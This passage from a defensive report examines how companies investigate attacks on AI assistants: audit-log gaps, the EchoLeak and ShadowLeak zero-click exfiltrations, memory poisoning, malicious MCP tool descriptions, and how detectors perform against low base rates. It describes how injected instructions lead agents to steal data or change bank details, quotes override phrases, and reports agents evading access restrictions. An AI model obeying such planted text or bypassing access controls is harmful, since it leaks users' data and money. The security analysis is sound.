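Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft on 4 July. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him on 2 August that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It did not give the flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and on 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose it. Microsoft first explained that the fix would reach everyone automatically, so customers had nothing to do. When Korman objected that this was not the company's published policy, Microsoft replied that it had not rated the flaw "critical".

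The first explanation doesn't account for how customers use the log. A company that had cleared an employee because the log showed no access to a file had reason to reopen the case, but could do so only if someone told it about the gap. Microsoft has since handled at least one other flaw differently. Its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that users don't need to take any action and that the entry exists to provide transparency.

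In logs from before 18 August 2025, an entry that lists a file is still good evidence that Copilot accessed it, but a missing entry is poor evidence that Copilot did not. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same issue at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so the logs may have been unreliable for a year or more. Korman's account does not estimate how many requests went unrecorded, so a company cannot correct for the gap by assuming that a certain percentage of entries is missing.

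Most customers can no longer check, because Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. Records from before the fix would have expired by mid-February 2026 unless the customer had exported them or arranged for longer retention. The compliance records that Microsoft stores in users' mailboxes might help customers who still have old ones. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated Korman's request after the fix and found the files Copilot had consulted listed in both the audit record and the compliance records. But the list in the compliance records seemed to be a recent addition, so older ones may not have it.

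Korman found the gap by doing something that should have been logged and then checking the log for it. The security company Datadog used the same method on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog Security Labs describes creating an agent, changing its settings, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with Microsoft's list of recorded events. Four kinds of event were missing, including the one for switching off an agent's conversation logging. All four appeared when Datadog retested in October 2025, after Microsoft's fix. Two were missing again in November and were still logged unreliably in March 2026, so a company that tested its log only in October would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

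### EchoLeak and the claim that nobody was affected

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Goldman (2025) outlines the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The email contained hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot read the email, it could follow these instructions, collect sensitive information from internal files and send it to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Copilot hid the source of the instructions.

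Microsoft told Fortune, which published Goldman's article, that its customers were unaffected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that, according to Microsoft's disclosure, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Cybersecurity Dive reports a more cautious view from Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, who said there was no evidence of attacks on customers but that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently.

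Gruss's statement is plausible but proves little, since an outside research company would not normally see customers' logs. Microsoft made a claim about every customer for as long as the flaw existed, but did not explain in its statement to Fortune how it had checked. As the service's operator, Microsoft could have searched for requests in which Copilot's input combined an outside email with internal files and its output then contained an address on an unfamiliar server. Much normal office work would meet the first condition, so the search would rely mainly on the address to narrow the results. Network logs could then show whether anything had contacted that server, which is when the data would have left.

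Such a search can cover only the period for which Microsoft had kept Copilot's outputs and the network logs. Investigators could also search mailboxes for the attack emails, but they would miss deleted messages and instructions with unfamiliar wording. The audit log's injection flag probably would not have helped, because the attack got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect injected instructions, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*.

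A customer who wanted to check Microsoft's claim had even less evidence. The customer's audit log listed the resources Copilot had accessed but not the passages, and a flaw that Korman later reported may already have been causing the log to omit some resources. The omissions occurred when a user asked Copilot not to link to its source. EchoLeak also involved an answer that concealed its source, but Korman's account concerns files, so it is unclear whether emails could go missing from the log in the same way.

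### Instructions that wait in memory

In EchoLeak and the supplier case, the planted text and the harmful act belong to the same request, so one complete trace would contain both. Memory poisoning puts them in separate requests. Suppose the supplier's file had made the assistant save a note that the company wanted this supplier paid into a different account. The clerk would get an accurate summary, and the account number would stay the same. Three weeks later, when a colleague asked the assistant to prepare the supplier's record for the next payment run, the assistant would read its note and change the number.

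The trace of the second request contains the colleague's question, the note and the tool call, but not the file. The note looks like something an employee once asked for. Nobody has a reason to open the trace of the clerk's request, which contains the injection point (the step at which the attacker's text entered the model's input).

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks work across sessions in this way. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An agent did each task in a fresh session, with only its memory carried over. In the standard tests, the only attack was one malicious instruction, which the researchers added to a single tool result in the first session. They tested five memory systems, checking whether each stored the instruction and returned it in later sessions, and whether the agent then acted on it.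 The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work. The last column gives results for instructions that the researchers tuned to each memory system using another model.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction (% of runs) | Returned it (% of later sessions) | Agent acted on it (% of later sessions) | Agent acted at least once (% of runs) | Same, with tuned text |
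|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Before tuning, the instruction succeeded in the session where it arrived in only 21% to 25% of runs. With A-MEM, at least 73% of runs therefore ended that first session with the instruction in memory but no harmful action taken. A security team reviewing the tool calls from those sessions would have seen the agent doing its normal work.

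Finding the text in memory doesn't prove that it later reached the model. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but the instruction was missing from the facts Graphiti returned for a later query. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the memory system returned for each request, as well as a copy of its contents.

Deleting the original poisoned entry may not end the attack. When an agent acts on that entry, the memory system may save an account of what the agent did, and this new entry contains the same instruction. Yang and colleagues distinguished the new entries from the original ones by comparing copies of the memory from before and after the first session. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that received poisoned memory received at least one new entry, and tuning the instruction raised that to about 63%.

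The attack was less effective against busier memories. In a harder set of tests, the researchers first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed the four kinds of task. Even when the instructions were tuned, the agent acted on them in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But a single success is enough for an attacker who wants to redirect one payment, and with Memora the agent acted on the instructions at least once in 45% of runs.

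A few test questions are unlikely to expose a poisoned memory in an assistant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories through documents, then started new conversations without those documents. Their retrieval system selected the false memory for 90% to 98% of requests on a related topic, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Planting false memories by hand also worked in 24 of 25 attempts on each of two public chat services, ChatGPT and Claude. Defences against ordinary prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), so a company can't assume that a filter at the endpoint will keep false memories out.

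Connecting the two sessions requires a record, for each memory entry, of the request and document it came from and any later changes to its text. The session's trace may not contain this because, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, some memory systems use a separate process that saves notes later, outside the conversation. The record also has to be kept for as long as the entry. If the manufacturer deleted its traces after 180 days but let the assistant keep its notes for years, an old note could lead the assistant to redirect a payment after all evidence of the note's origin had been deleted.

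### Decoy documents

Some companies plant files that nobody has a reason to open, so that any access to them is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to the security researcher Lance Spitzner, who listed fake files, accounts, database records and passwords as kinds of "honeytoken". A service called Canarytokens offers documents that alert their owner when someone opens them. The alert usually depends on the program that opens the file. A retrieval system that only extracts the text may never trigger it, so for an AI assistant the alert has to come from the retrieval log.

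Suppose the manufacturer adds a decoy file of invented bank details for executive bonuses. If the log shows that the assistant retrieved it, the manufacturer knows that a search from a particular account reached the file and that the account's access rights allowed this. The retrieval does not prove an attack, because the search returns the closest matches it can find, and an innocent question about this year's bonuses could bring up the decoy. The employee who asked might also get the invented details in the answer.

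*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) proposes adding meaningless strings to retrieved passages before the model reads them, and treating any string that appears in the output as a sign that someone is copying the document store. A string in the output is better evidence than a record of retrieval alone, because it shows that the model reproduced part of its input. The method might also flag an employee who asked for an exact quotation, and it might miss an attacker who asked for a summary or a translation.

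A decoy would not have caught the attack on the supplier's record, because the attacker wanted to change one real account number and had no need to look through other files. Decoys work best against people or agents who search widely because they don't know where the valuable data is.

There is little evidence on how well decoys work against AI agents that carry out intrusions. *Optional Traps* (2026) tests fake assets and a fake credential against such agents. It notes that few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally secure one that doesn't. Its experiments include that comparison, to separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of fixing a real weakness.

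## What do records of an agent's tool calls show?

The endpoint and retrieval logs record what the manufacturer's assistant read. The company lost its money because the assistant then called a tool that edits supplier records. An assistant that can do this is an agent, which is software in which a model chooses a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. A record of an agent's tool calls is the most direct evidence of what it did.

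### Fields in a tool-call record

| Field | Question it answers | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What did the agent ask to run? | The tool that edits supplier records |
| Arguments | With what details? | The supplier's name and the new account number |
| Result | Did the operation succeed, and what came back? | The database confirmed the change |
| Identity | Whose credentials did the call use? | The assistant's own account |
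| Permission | Which rule allowed the call at that moment? | The assistant may edit supplier records |
| Approval | Did a person agree to it? | Nobody had to |
| Link to the preceding input | Which request and which model call led to it? | The clerk's request for a summary |

The tool call's arguments include the new account number but not the old one, so the company also needs the database's change history to reverse the edit.

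Identity and permission are hard to record well. Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that every agent needs its own identity and a named owner, because shared accounts and borrowed user credentials make it difficult to tell who acted. Goli also wants software outside the model to decide whether each call may go ahead, and to record the decision, the version of the policy and any human approval. The version matters because permissions may have changed by the time an investigator looks up the assistant's access rights, five weeks after the edit.

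Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send customers a record with several of these fields. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, each tool call produces an event showing whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user approved it, rejected it or had already given permission. All events that follow from one prompt share a number. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters an address to receive the events. Even then, current versions omit the prompts, Claude's responses and the tools' inputs unless the customer turns them on.

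With the default settings, a company in the manufacturer's position would see that a tool call had succeeded in a fraction of a second, but not the account number. It might not even see which tool had run. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Cowork includes the names of MCP servers and their tools only in the optional detail.

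### A permitted act under valid credentials

If the manufacturer had kept every field in the table, the record would prove that the assistant's account replaced the supplier's bank details at a specific second, using a permission the company had given it. Security tools that look for failed logins, unfamiliar devices or refused requests would have found nothing.

The edit would have looked the same if the supplier had changed banks and the clerk had asked the assistant to update the record, or if the model had taken a wrong number from an old invoice. Only the link to the preceding input helps to distinguish these cases, and only if the company kept the text of that input. Goli writes that investigators without that history can reconstruct what an agent did but cannot reliably establish what influenced it.

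An approval step might have prevented the fraud. The clerk had asked for a summary, so a request to confirm a new bank account would have seemed strange. But if the clerk had clicked "yes" without reading, the log would contain a misleading record of an employee's consent to a fraudulent change, and investigators might have suspected the clerk. They would need to know what the clerk saw on the screen as well as what the clerk clicked.

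Approvals are also less informative when people give them in advance. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that, by default, members must approve connected tools that can change data again in each new task. An administrator can let members approve such a tool for all tasks at once. Once a member does so, a call an attacker provoked and a call the member wanted would both appear in the log as automatic.

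### Three places to record a tool call

A company can record a tool call inside the agent framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system or service that carries out the operation.

| Recording point | What it could show in the supplier case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The clerk's question, the passages and the tool call, in order | What a tool does once it has started another program |
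| Gateway | The call's arguments, its credentials and the decision to allow it | Calls that take another route; usually the question and the passages |
| Operating system | The assistant's program connecting to the finance database | The reason for the connection |
| Receiving service | The old and new account numbers | The clerk, the file and the model |

An agent's framework is the software that passes text between the model and its tools, so it can store a call next to the request that led to it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command, which tells the operating system to run a program, can lead to actions the framework doesn't see. The framework might log that a script ran successfully but not that the script opened files unrelated to the task.

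A gateway can block tool calls as well as record them, and one gateway can serve agents from several makers, but it works only for calls that pass through it. In Cowork, a company's limits on network access do not apply to web search, web fetching or MCP tools. Anthropic's servers fetch the web pages, so a gateway on the company's own network would not carry those requests. The provider may have its own gateway. Anthropic says that when Claude Code, its programming agent, runs in Anthropic's cloud, all outbound traffic goes through a proxy for audit logging.

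Programs normally have to ask the operating system to open a file or a connection, so an agent has more trouble avoiding operating-system records. But these records are hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same in them as a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

Network traffic records can still reveal actions that no ordinary task would explain. Goli describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

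The service that receives a tool call has the best evidence of what the call did, but often has the worst evidence of what caused it. The manufacturer's finance database, for example, names only the assistant's account as the editor. When the service belongs to another organisation, its staff may not know that an agent was involved. Goli gives the example of an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines. On 18 June 2026, the agent found a way around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency Services Australia received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

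### Joining model traffic to system events

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which combines the text going to and from the model with records from the operating system and doesn't require changes to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs in the core of the operating system. One program copies the agent's messages when the machine encrypts or decrypts them. Another reports which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which connections it makes.

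AgentSight then matches the model's responses to the events that followed. It checks whether the agent, or a program the agent started, caused each event, and whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response. It also looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the response and the event. A second language model reads the combined record and describes anything suspicious.

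Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, with and without AgentSight, running each version three times.

| Task | Without AgentSight (seconds) | With AgentSight (seconds) | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 | 132.33 | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 | 23.64 | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 | 92.72 | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. The figures are rough because the largest percentage amounts to 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time could easily vary by that much between runs. Still, they suggest that recording at this level need not slow an agent noticeably. The second model also uses resources that the timings do not measure.

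In the security test, the researchers told an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read a system file listing user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

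A framework log might have shown only a successful build command, so the combined record was an improvement in this case. But it was one attack, and the researchers did not measure how often ordinary work would also get a high score.

For the manufacturer, the combined record would have contained the clerk's question, the planted instruction and the connection to the finance database that came right after the model's response. The edit happened on another machine, so the manufacturer would still have needed the database's change history. The manufacturer could install AgentSight only on machines it controls, so it could not use the tool to record agents that run on a provider's servers.

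### Why a completed task is weak evidence of safety

The clerk received an accurate summary of the delivery terms. If the manufacturer had judged its assistant by task completion, it would have counted this request as a success.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent can complete a task and still do something unauthorised. An agent that uses MCP reads a description of each available tool, written by whoever runs the tool. The researchers set up their own server and wrote a description that led agents to make one extra call after finishing the user's task. That call gave the researchers' tool the user's request, the data the agent had retrieved and the agent's answer. They tried this on 555 tasks with four models and five services, including GitHub and PayPal.

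That makes 20 pairs of model and service. In two of them, GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call, so those pairs don't show whether it would resist. In the other 18, agents made the unauthorised call in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and the rate was at least 80% in 15 pairs. The share of tasks agents completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points in 16 of the 18.

Six of those 16 pairs are weaker evidence than the others because they come from two sets of difficult tasks. Agents completed only 11% to 22% of these tasks even without the attack, so the attack could not have lowered the rate by much. In the other ten pairs, agents completed 57% to 94% of tasks without the attack, and the largest change under attack was an improvement.

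In the two remaining pairs, GPT-5's completion rate fell from 72.1% to 50.6% on GitHub and from 51.0% to 32.6% on the mapping service Mapbox, while it made the extra call every time. Hu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the attack, but a company normally sees each task once. It would have trouble using even a fall of this size as an alarm, because it cannot tell how many tasks its agents would have completed without an attack.

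Token counts were an inconsistent clue. They rose in 13 of the 18 pairs (for example, from 49,500 to 76,000 for Claude Sonnet 4 on GitHub) but fell for GPT-5 on all three services where it worked.

The attack requires someone to connect the attacker's server to the agent first. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may comply less often. Hu and colleagues also saw the extra call in Cursor and Claude Desktop, which people use every day, but did not measure how often it happened there.

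In a complete tool-call log, the attack appears as an extra entry after the last call that the task needed. Hu and colleagues suggest audit logs that account for the order of calls. To recognise the extra entry, an analyst would still have to know which calls the task needed, because many companies connect tools that are meant to save a copy of the agent's work.

### ShadowLeak and the provider's servers

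The companies in Log-To-Leak's scenario could have logged the extra call themselves, but Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the stolen data left without passing through the customer's systems. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and, with the user's permission, their email and files.

Radware, a security company, sent a test mailbox one email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to research that day's messages, it read the email, took personal details from another message and sent them to a server Radware controlled. The user did not have to click on anything and saw no sign of the transfer. After several versions failed, Radware found one that worked every time in repeated tests.

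In earlier attacks such as EchoLeak, data left the company when the user's application displayed content from the attacker, so the company's network might have logged the connection. Deep Research contacted the attacker's server from OpenAI's cloud, so the company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its computers could not record the request.

Radware (2025) goes further in its press release, stating that ShadowLeak "leaves no network level evidence" for the business customer to find. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim follows from where the agent runs. It applies only to network records. The attacker's email might still be in the mailbox, although it would not prove that any data had left.

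Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so the agent could no longer attach stolen data to the end of a link. Radware later found a way around this restriction. It reported the new flaw in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

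Radware announced ShadowLeak on 18 September 2025. A customer who wanted to know whether anyone had used it would have needed OpenAI's records. OpenAI currently keeps compliance logs for 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. If the same limit applied in 2025, the logs from before the fix had already expired by the day of the announcement, and only customers who had downloaded them would still have had a copy.

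### What agent products leave out of customers' logs

Vendors' records of their agents improved during 2026. In March, an archived version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a customer's reviewers use to retrieve records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced that the API covered both Cowork and Claude Code. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the Claude Code coverage to 11 August.

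The best-known gap in OpenAI's logs involved Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI told customers in *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* that Atlas sent nothing to the compliance logs. The gap disappeared with the product, which OpenAI scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*.

Several gaps remain in the vendors' current documentation.

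| Product | What a customer can retrieve | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork and Claude Code on an employee's computer (Enterprise plan) | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | System prompt, tool descriptions and MCP settings; all sessions under zero retention |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | No transcript | The whole session |
| Claude Code with a developer's API key, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | No transcript | The whole session |
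| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Compliance logs, including conversations | Entries over 30 days old that the customer did not download |
| Other ChatGPT plans | No access to the compliance logs | All of these logs |

The exclusions for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* and apply to the Compliance API, so a customer may still have other records, such as a cloud service's invocation log. But employees can switch between these versions of Claude Code in the course of normal work, so a reviewer who finds no transcript for an afternoon can't rule out that the employee used the agent then.

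A transcript also records only part of what happened. According to Anthropic, the transcript of a session on an employee's computer covers the requests that reached Claude and Claude's replies, "not what occurred on the device". If a tool started a program that copied files elsewhere, the transcript would include only what the tool reported back. A company can run its own security sensor inside the virtual machine that Cowork uses on an employee's computer, but this feature is in beta and does not cover cloud sessions.

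In an attack like Log-To-Leak, the instruction that causes the extra tool call is in the tool's description, which is missing from the transcript. A reviewer could find the call and much of the data it sent, although Anthropic cuts each tool input at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more. To find the instruction, the company would need its own copy of every description its agents had read, including old versions, because whoever runs the server can change the text.

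OpenAI's logs now include a good deal of agent activity. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, says it can import records of tool calls by OpenAI's programming agent Codex, runs of custom workspace agents, and their calls to connected services. A company that sets up a daily download can keep these records as long as it likes, but if it waits until an incident, it can get only the last 30 days.

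The manufacturer's assistant is the company's own application, and vendors record the least for customers who build their own. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ, says that the Compliance API provides administrative events but no prompts or responses for applications that use an API key. If the manufacturer's assistant had used one, the company would have had to record the tool calls itself.

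Some of these customers can also turn off the Compliance API. Anthropic's activity log records who did so and when, the kind of event that Datadog found missing from Copilot Studio's log. Anthropic's log then records no further activity until someone turns the API back on, and nobody can recover the activity from that period.

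## How well do detectors tell attacks from ordinary use?

The manufacturer could have kept complete records of what its assistant read and did and still missed the attack, because nobody reads thousands of prompts, passages and tool calls a day. Companies therefore use detectors, which are rules, classifiers or models that flag activity as a possible attack. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. An analyst looking at an alert needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision can be very low even when sensitivity is very high and the false positive rate is very low.

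### What each kind of detector reads

| Kind of detector | What it reads | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Known-phrase rule | Text, for wording from earlier attacks | An alert only if the attacker used a listed phrase |
| Trained classifier | One piece of text, usually without the user's request | Perhaps an alert, but perhaps also for honest letters about new bank details |
| Second model as judge | The user's request and what the agent read or did | Probably an alert, since the clerk asked for a summary and the assistant changed an account |
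| Comparison with usual behaviour | Patterns in tool calls and data access | Probably nothing, if the assistant edits supplier records every day |

Rules that match known phrases take little enough computation to run on everything. The phrases in Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* include "ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Attackers can evade such rules by rewording the instruction or by disguising it in ways that a model can often still read. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers putting invisible characters between letters, swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or splitting a command across several parts of a web page.

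A classifier learns from examples of text labelled as attacks or harmless. It gives each new text a score, and the company sets the score that triggers an alert. Salesforce, for example, develops classifiers to detect malicious intent in users' prompts. Many classifiers accept only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. If the software cuts off the rest, an instruction at the end of a long supplier file never reaches the classifier.

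A judge is a general language model used to assess another model's work. In Meta's AlignmentCheck, the judge receives the user's original request and a list of the agent's steps, then decides whether the newest step serves a goal the user didn't set. Its input includes the agent's tool calls but not the documents the agent reads, so the attacker's text never reaches it. But every step the agent takes requires another run of a large model.

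The last kind of detector models normal activity and flags departures from it. It can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but an attacker may be able to train such a detector to treat malicious activity as normal, as Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's AI systems handle a million interactions, of which 10 are attacks. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the harmless interactions. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, would be for attacks.

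In general, if *p* is the share of interactions that are attacks, *S* the sensitivity and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. Judging an alert without considering how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

| Attacks per million | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
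|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

A detector that caught every attack would barely increase the share of alerts that are real (second row). Cutting false positives a hundredfold would raise that share to about half.

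Axelsson (1999) showed how false alarms can outnumber real ones in intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even if a detector flagged all of those traces, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be real.

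Axelsson also worried about the person reading the alerts. He found no computer security experiments on how people respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. At ten minutes per alert, the 1,009 alerts in the example would take 168 hours to check. A company with one analyst would switch the detector off or stop reading its alerts. More than twenty years after Axelsson's paper, researchers still did not clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022).

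### What a second check changes

Suppose the company sends every alert to a second detector that has the same two rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. On average, the second detector confirms 8.1 of the 9 real attacks and only 1 of the 1,000 false alerts. About 89% of the remaining alerts are then real, and an analyst can read all of them in a morning. However, the company now misses an average of 1.9 attacks out of 10, up from 1 with the first detector alone.

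Two detectors rarely make unrelated mistakes. If both were trained on similar examples, the second might also flag a fifth of the harmless text that the first flagged. That would leave 200 false alerts beside the 8.1 real ones, so precision would be only about 4%.

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that use the web, provides some evidence that text detectors seldom flag the same harmless text. When it combined several detectors, the combination's false positive rate was nearly the sum of their separate rates. Requiring two of them to agree would therefore remove most false alarms. It would also miss real attacks, because the combination caught many more malicious emails and messages, for example, than the best single detector did.

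A second check works better when it uses different evidence. If a classifier flags a passage in a supplier's file, another classifier would process the same text and might make the same mistake. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had would settle whether the bank account in the file was real.

Checking only the activity where attacks are more common also raises the share of alerts that are real. The manufacturer might make 1,000 changes to suppliers' bank details in a year, one of them fraudulent. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate that checked only those changes would raise about one false alert a year, and about half its alerts would be real. This is because attacks are a hundred times as common among those changes as in what it checked before, even though the detector itself is no better.

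### How common are injection attempts?

The calculation requires the share of inputs that contain an attack. No source gives that share for documents and messages inside companies, but there are measurements for the public web.

Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, using 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They checked all 31,206 matches, grouping similar ones and inspecting pages by hand where necessary. About half of the matches (15,387) were real injections. Many of the others were tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

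In the crawl alone, the phrases matched text on 20,350 pages. Of these, 9,676 contained a real injection, which is about one in every 124,000 pages crawled. The other 10,674 were false alarms, a false positive rate of about 1 in 112,000. This is close to the rate Axelsson asked for, but slightly more than half the flagged pages were still harmless.

Khodayari and Acharya consider their count a lower bound because their list of phrases may miss injections that are disguised or not in English, and the number missed is unknown. The real injections came from 285 of the 24.8 million sites crawled, so an agent might read the web for months without encountering one and then visit a site with hundreds.

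Google had the same difficulty in its search for injections, described earlier. Each monthly snapshot it searched contains 2 to 3 billion pages, and most matches in a simple search were harmless, such as research papers and security blogs. Google reported that malicious cases grew by 32%, but not how many there were, so its figures don't give a base rate.

Unit 42 looked at data from its parent company's security products and found 22 techniques for building and hiding injections. One page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's payment account or delete a database. Unit 42's article quotes such commands and opens with a warning to AI agents not to follow them, so a detection rule that matches phrases could easily flag the article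 as an attack.

### Attempts and successes

These are all counts of attempts. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" using indirect injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use. Google saw only a small number of injections aimed at stealing data.

Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether injections from the web work. They gave 13 models 100 pages to summarise, each in four formats, and read the 5,200 responses. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 responses (1.6%). They complied in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text (8% for the small models), but in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which can show that text is hidden. The manufacturer's assistant receives plain text extracted from files, so it would be in the riskier group.

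Some of the apparent resistance was due to failed runs. Injections in raw web responses had the lowest success rate, at 0.2%, but the responses were so long that a quarter of the runs ended in an error. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. A warning in a model's answer is therefore good evidence that an attack was attempted, but it doesn't reliably show that the attack failed.

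An attacker also has little to gain from a summary. Most of the injections came from the sites' own operators, and the most common one asked the model to return random numbers. The 1.6% can't be used to estimate how often a carefully written instruction would change a bank account.

### Salesforce's 30 alerts a day

The best-known figures from real use come from *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a March 2026 talk by two security data scientists at Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets companies build their own agents. They reported that their system reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation. It does this without reading the prompts, which are customers' data.

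According to detailed notes on *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, its detection system compares sessions with past behaviour and covers 55,000 organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day. For each session, it measures things like the number of database calls, the share of the available data that the agent read, and whether the agent accessed fields it normally doesn't. It then calculates how far the session departs from what is normal for that user, agent and organisation. A session that is unusual for all three is less likely to be due to chance. Agents are more predictable than people, so adding a baseline for each agent reduced false positives.

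The team tried to improve detection by scoring how complex each database query was, because it expected attackers to need complicated ones. This failed because the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. New agents trigger many false alerts for about 14 days, until the system has learned their normal behavior. The system also runs in overnight batches, so an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the event. That would have been soon enough for the manufacturer, which didn't pay the invoice for five weeks, but too late to stop someone copying confidential files.

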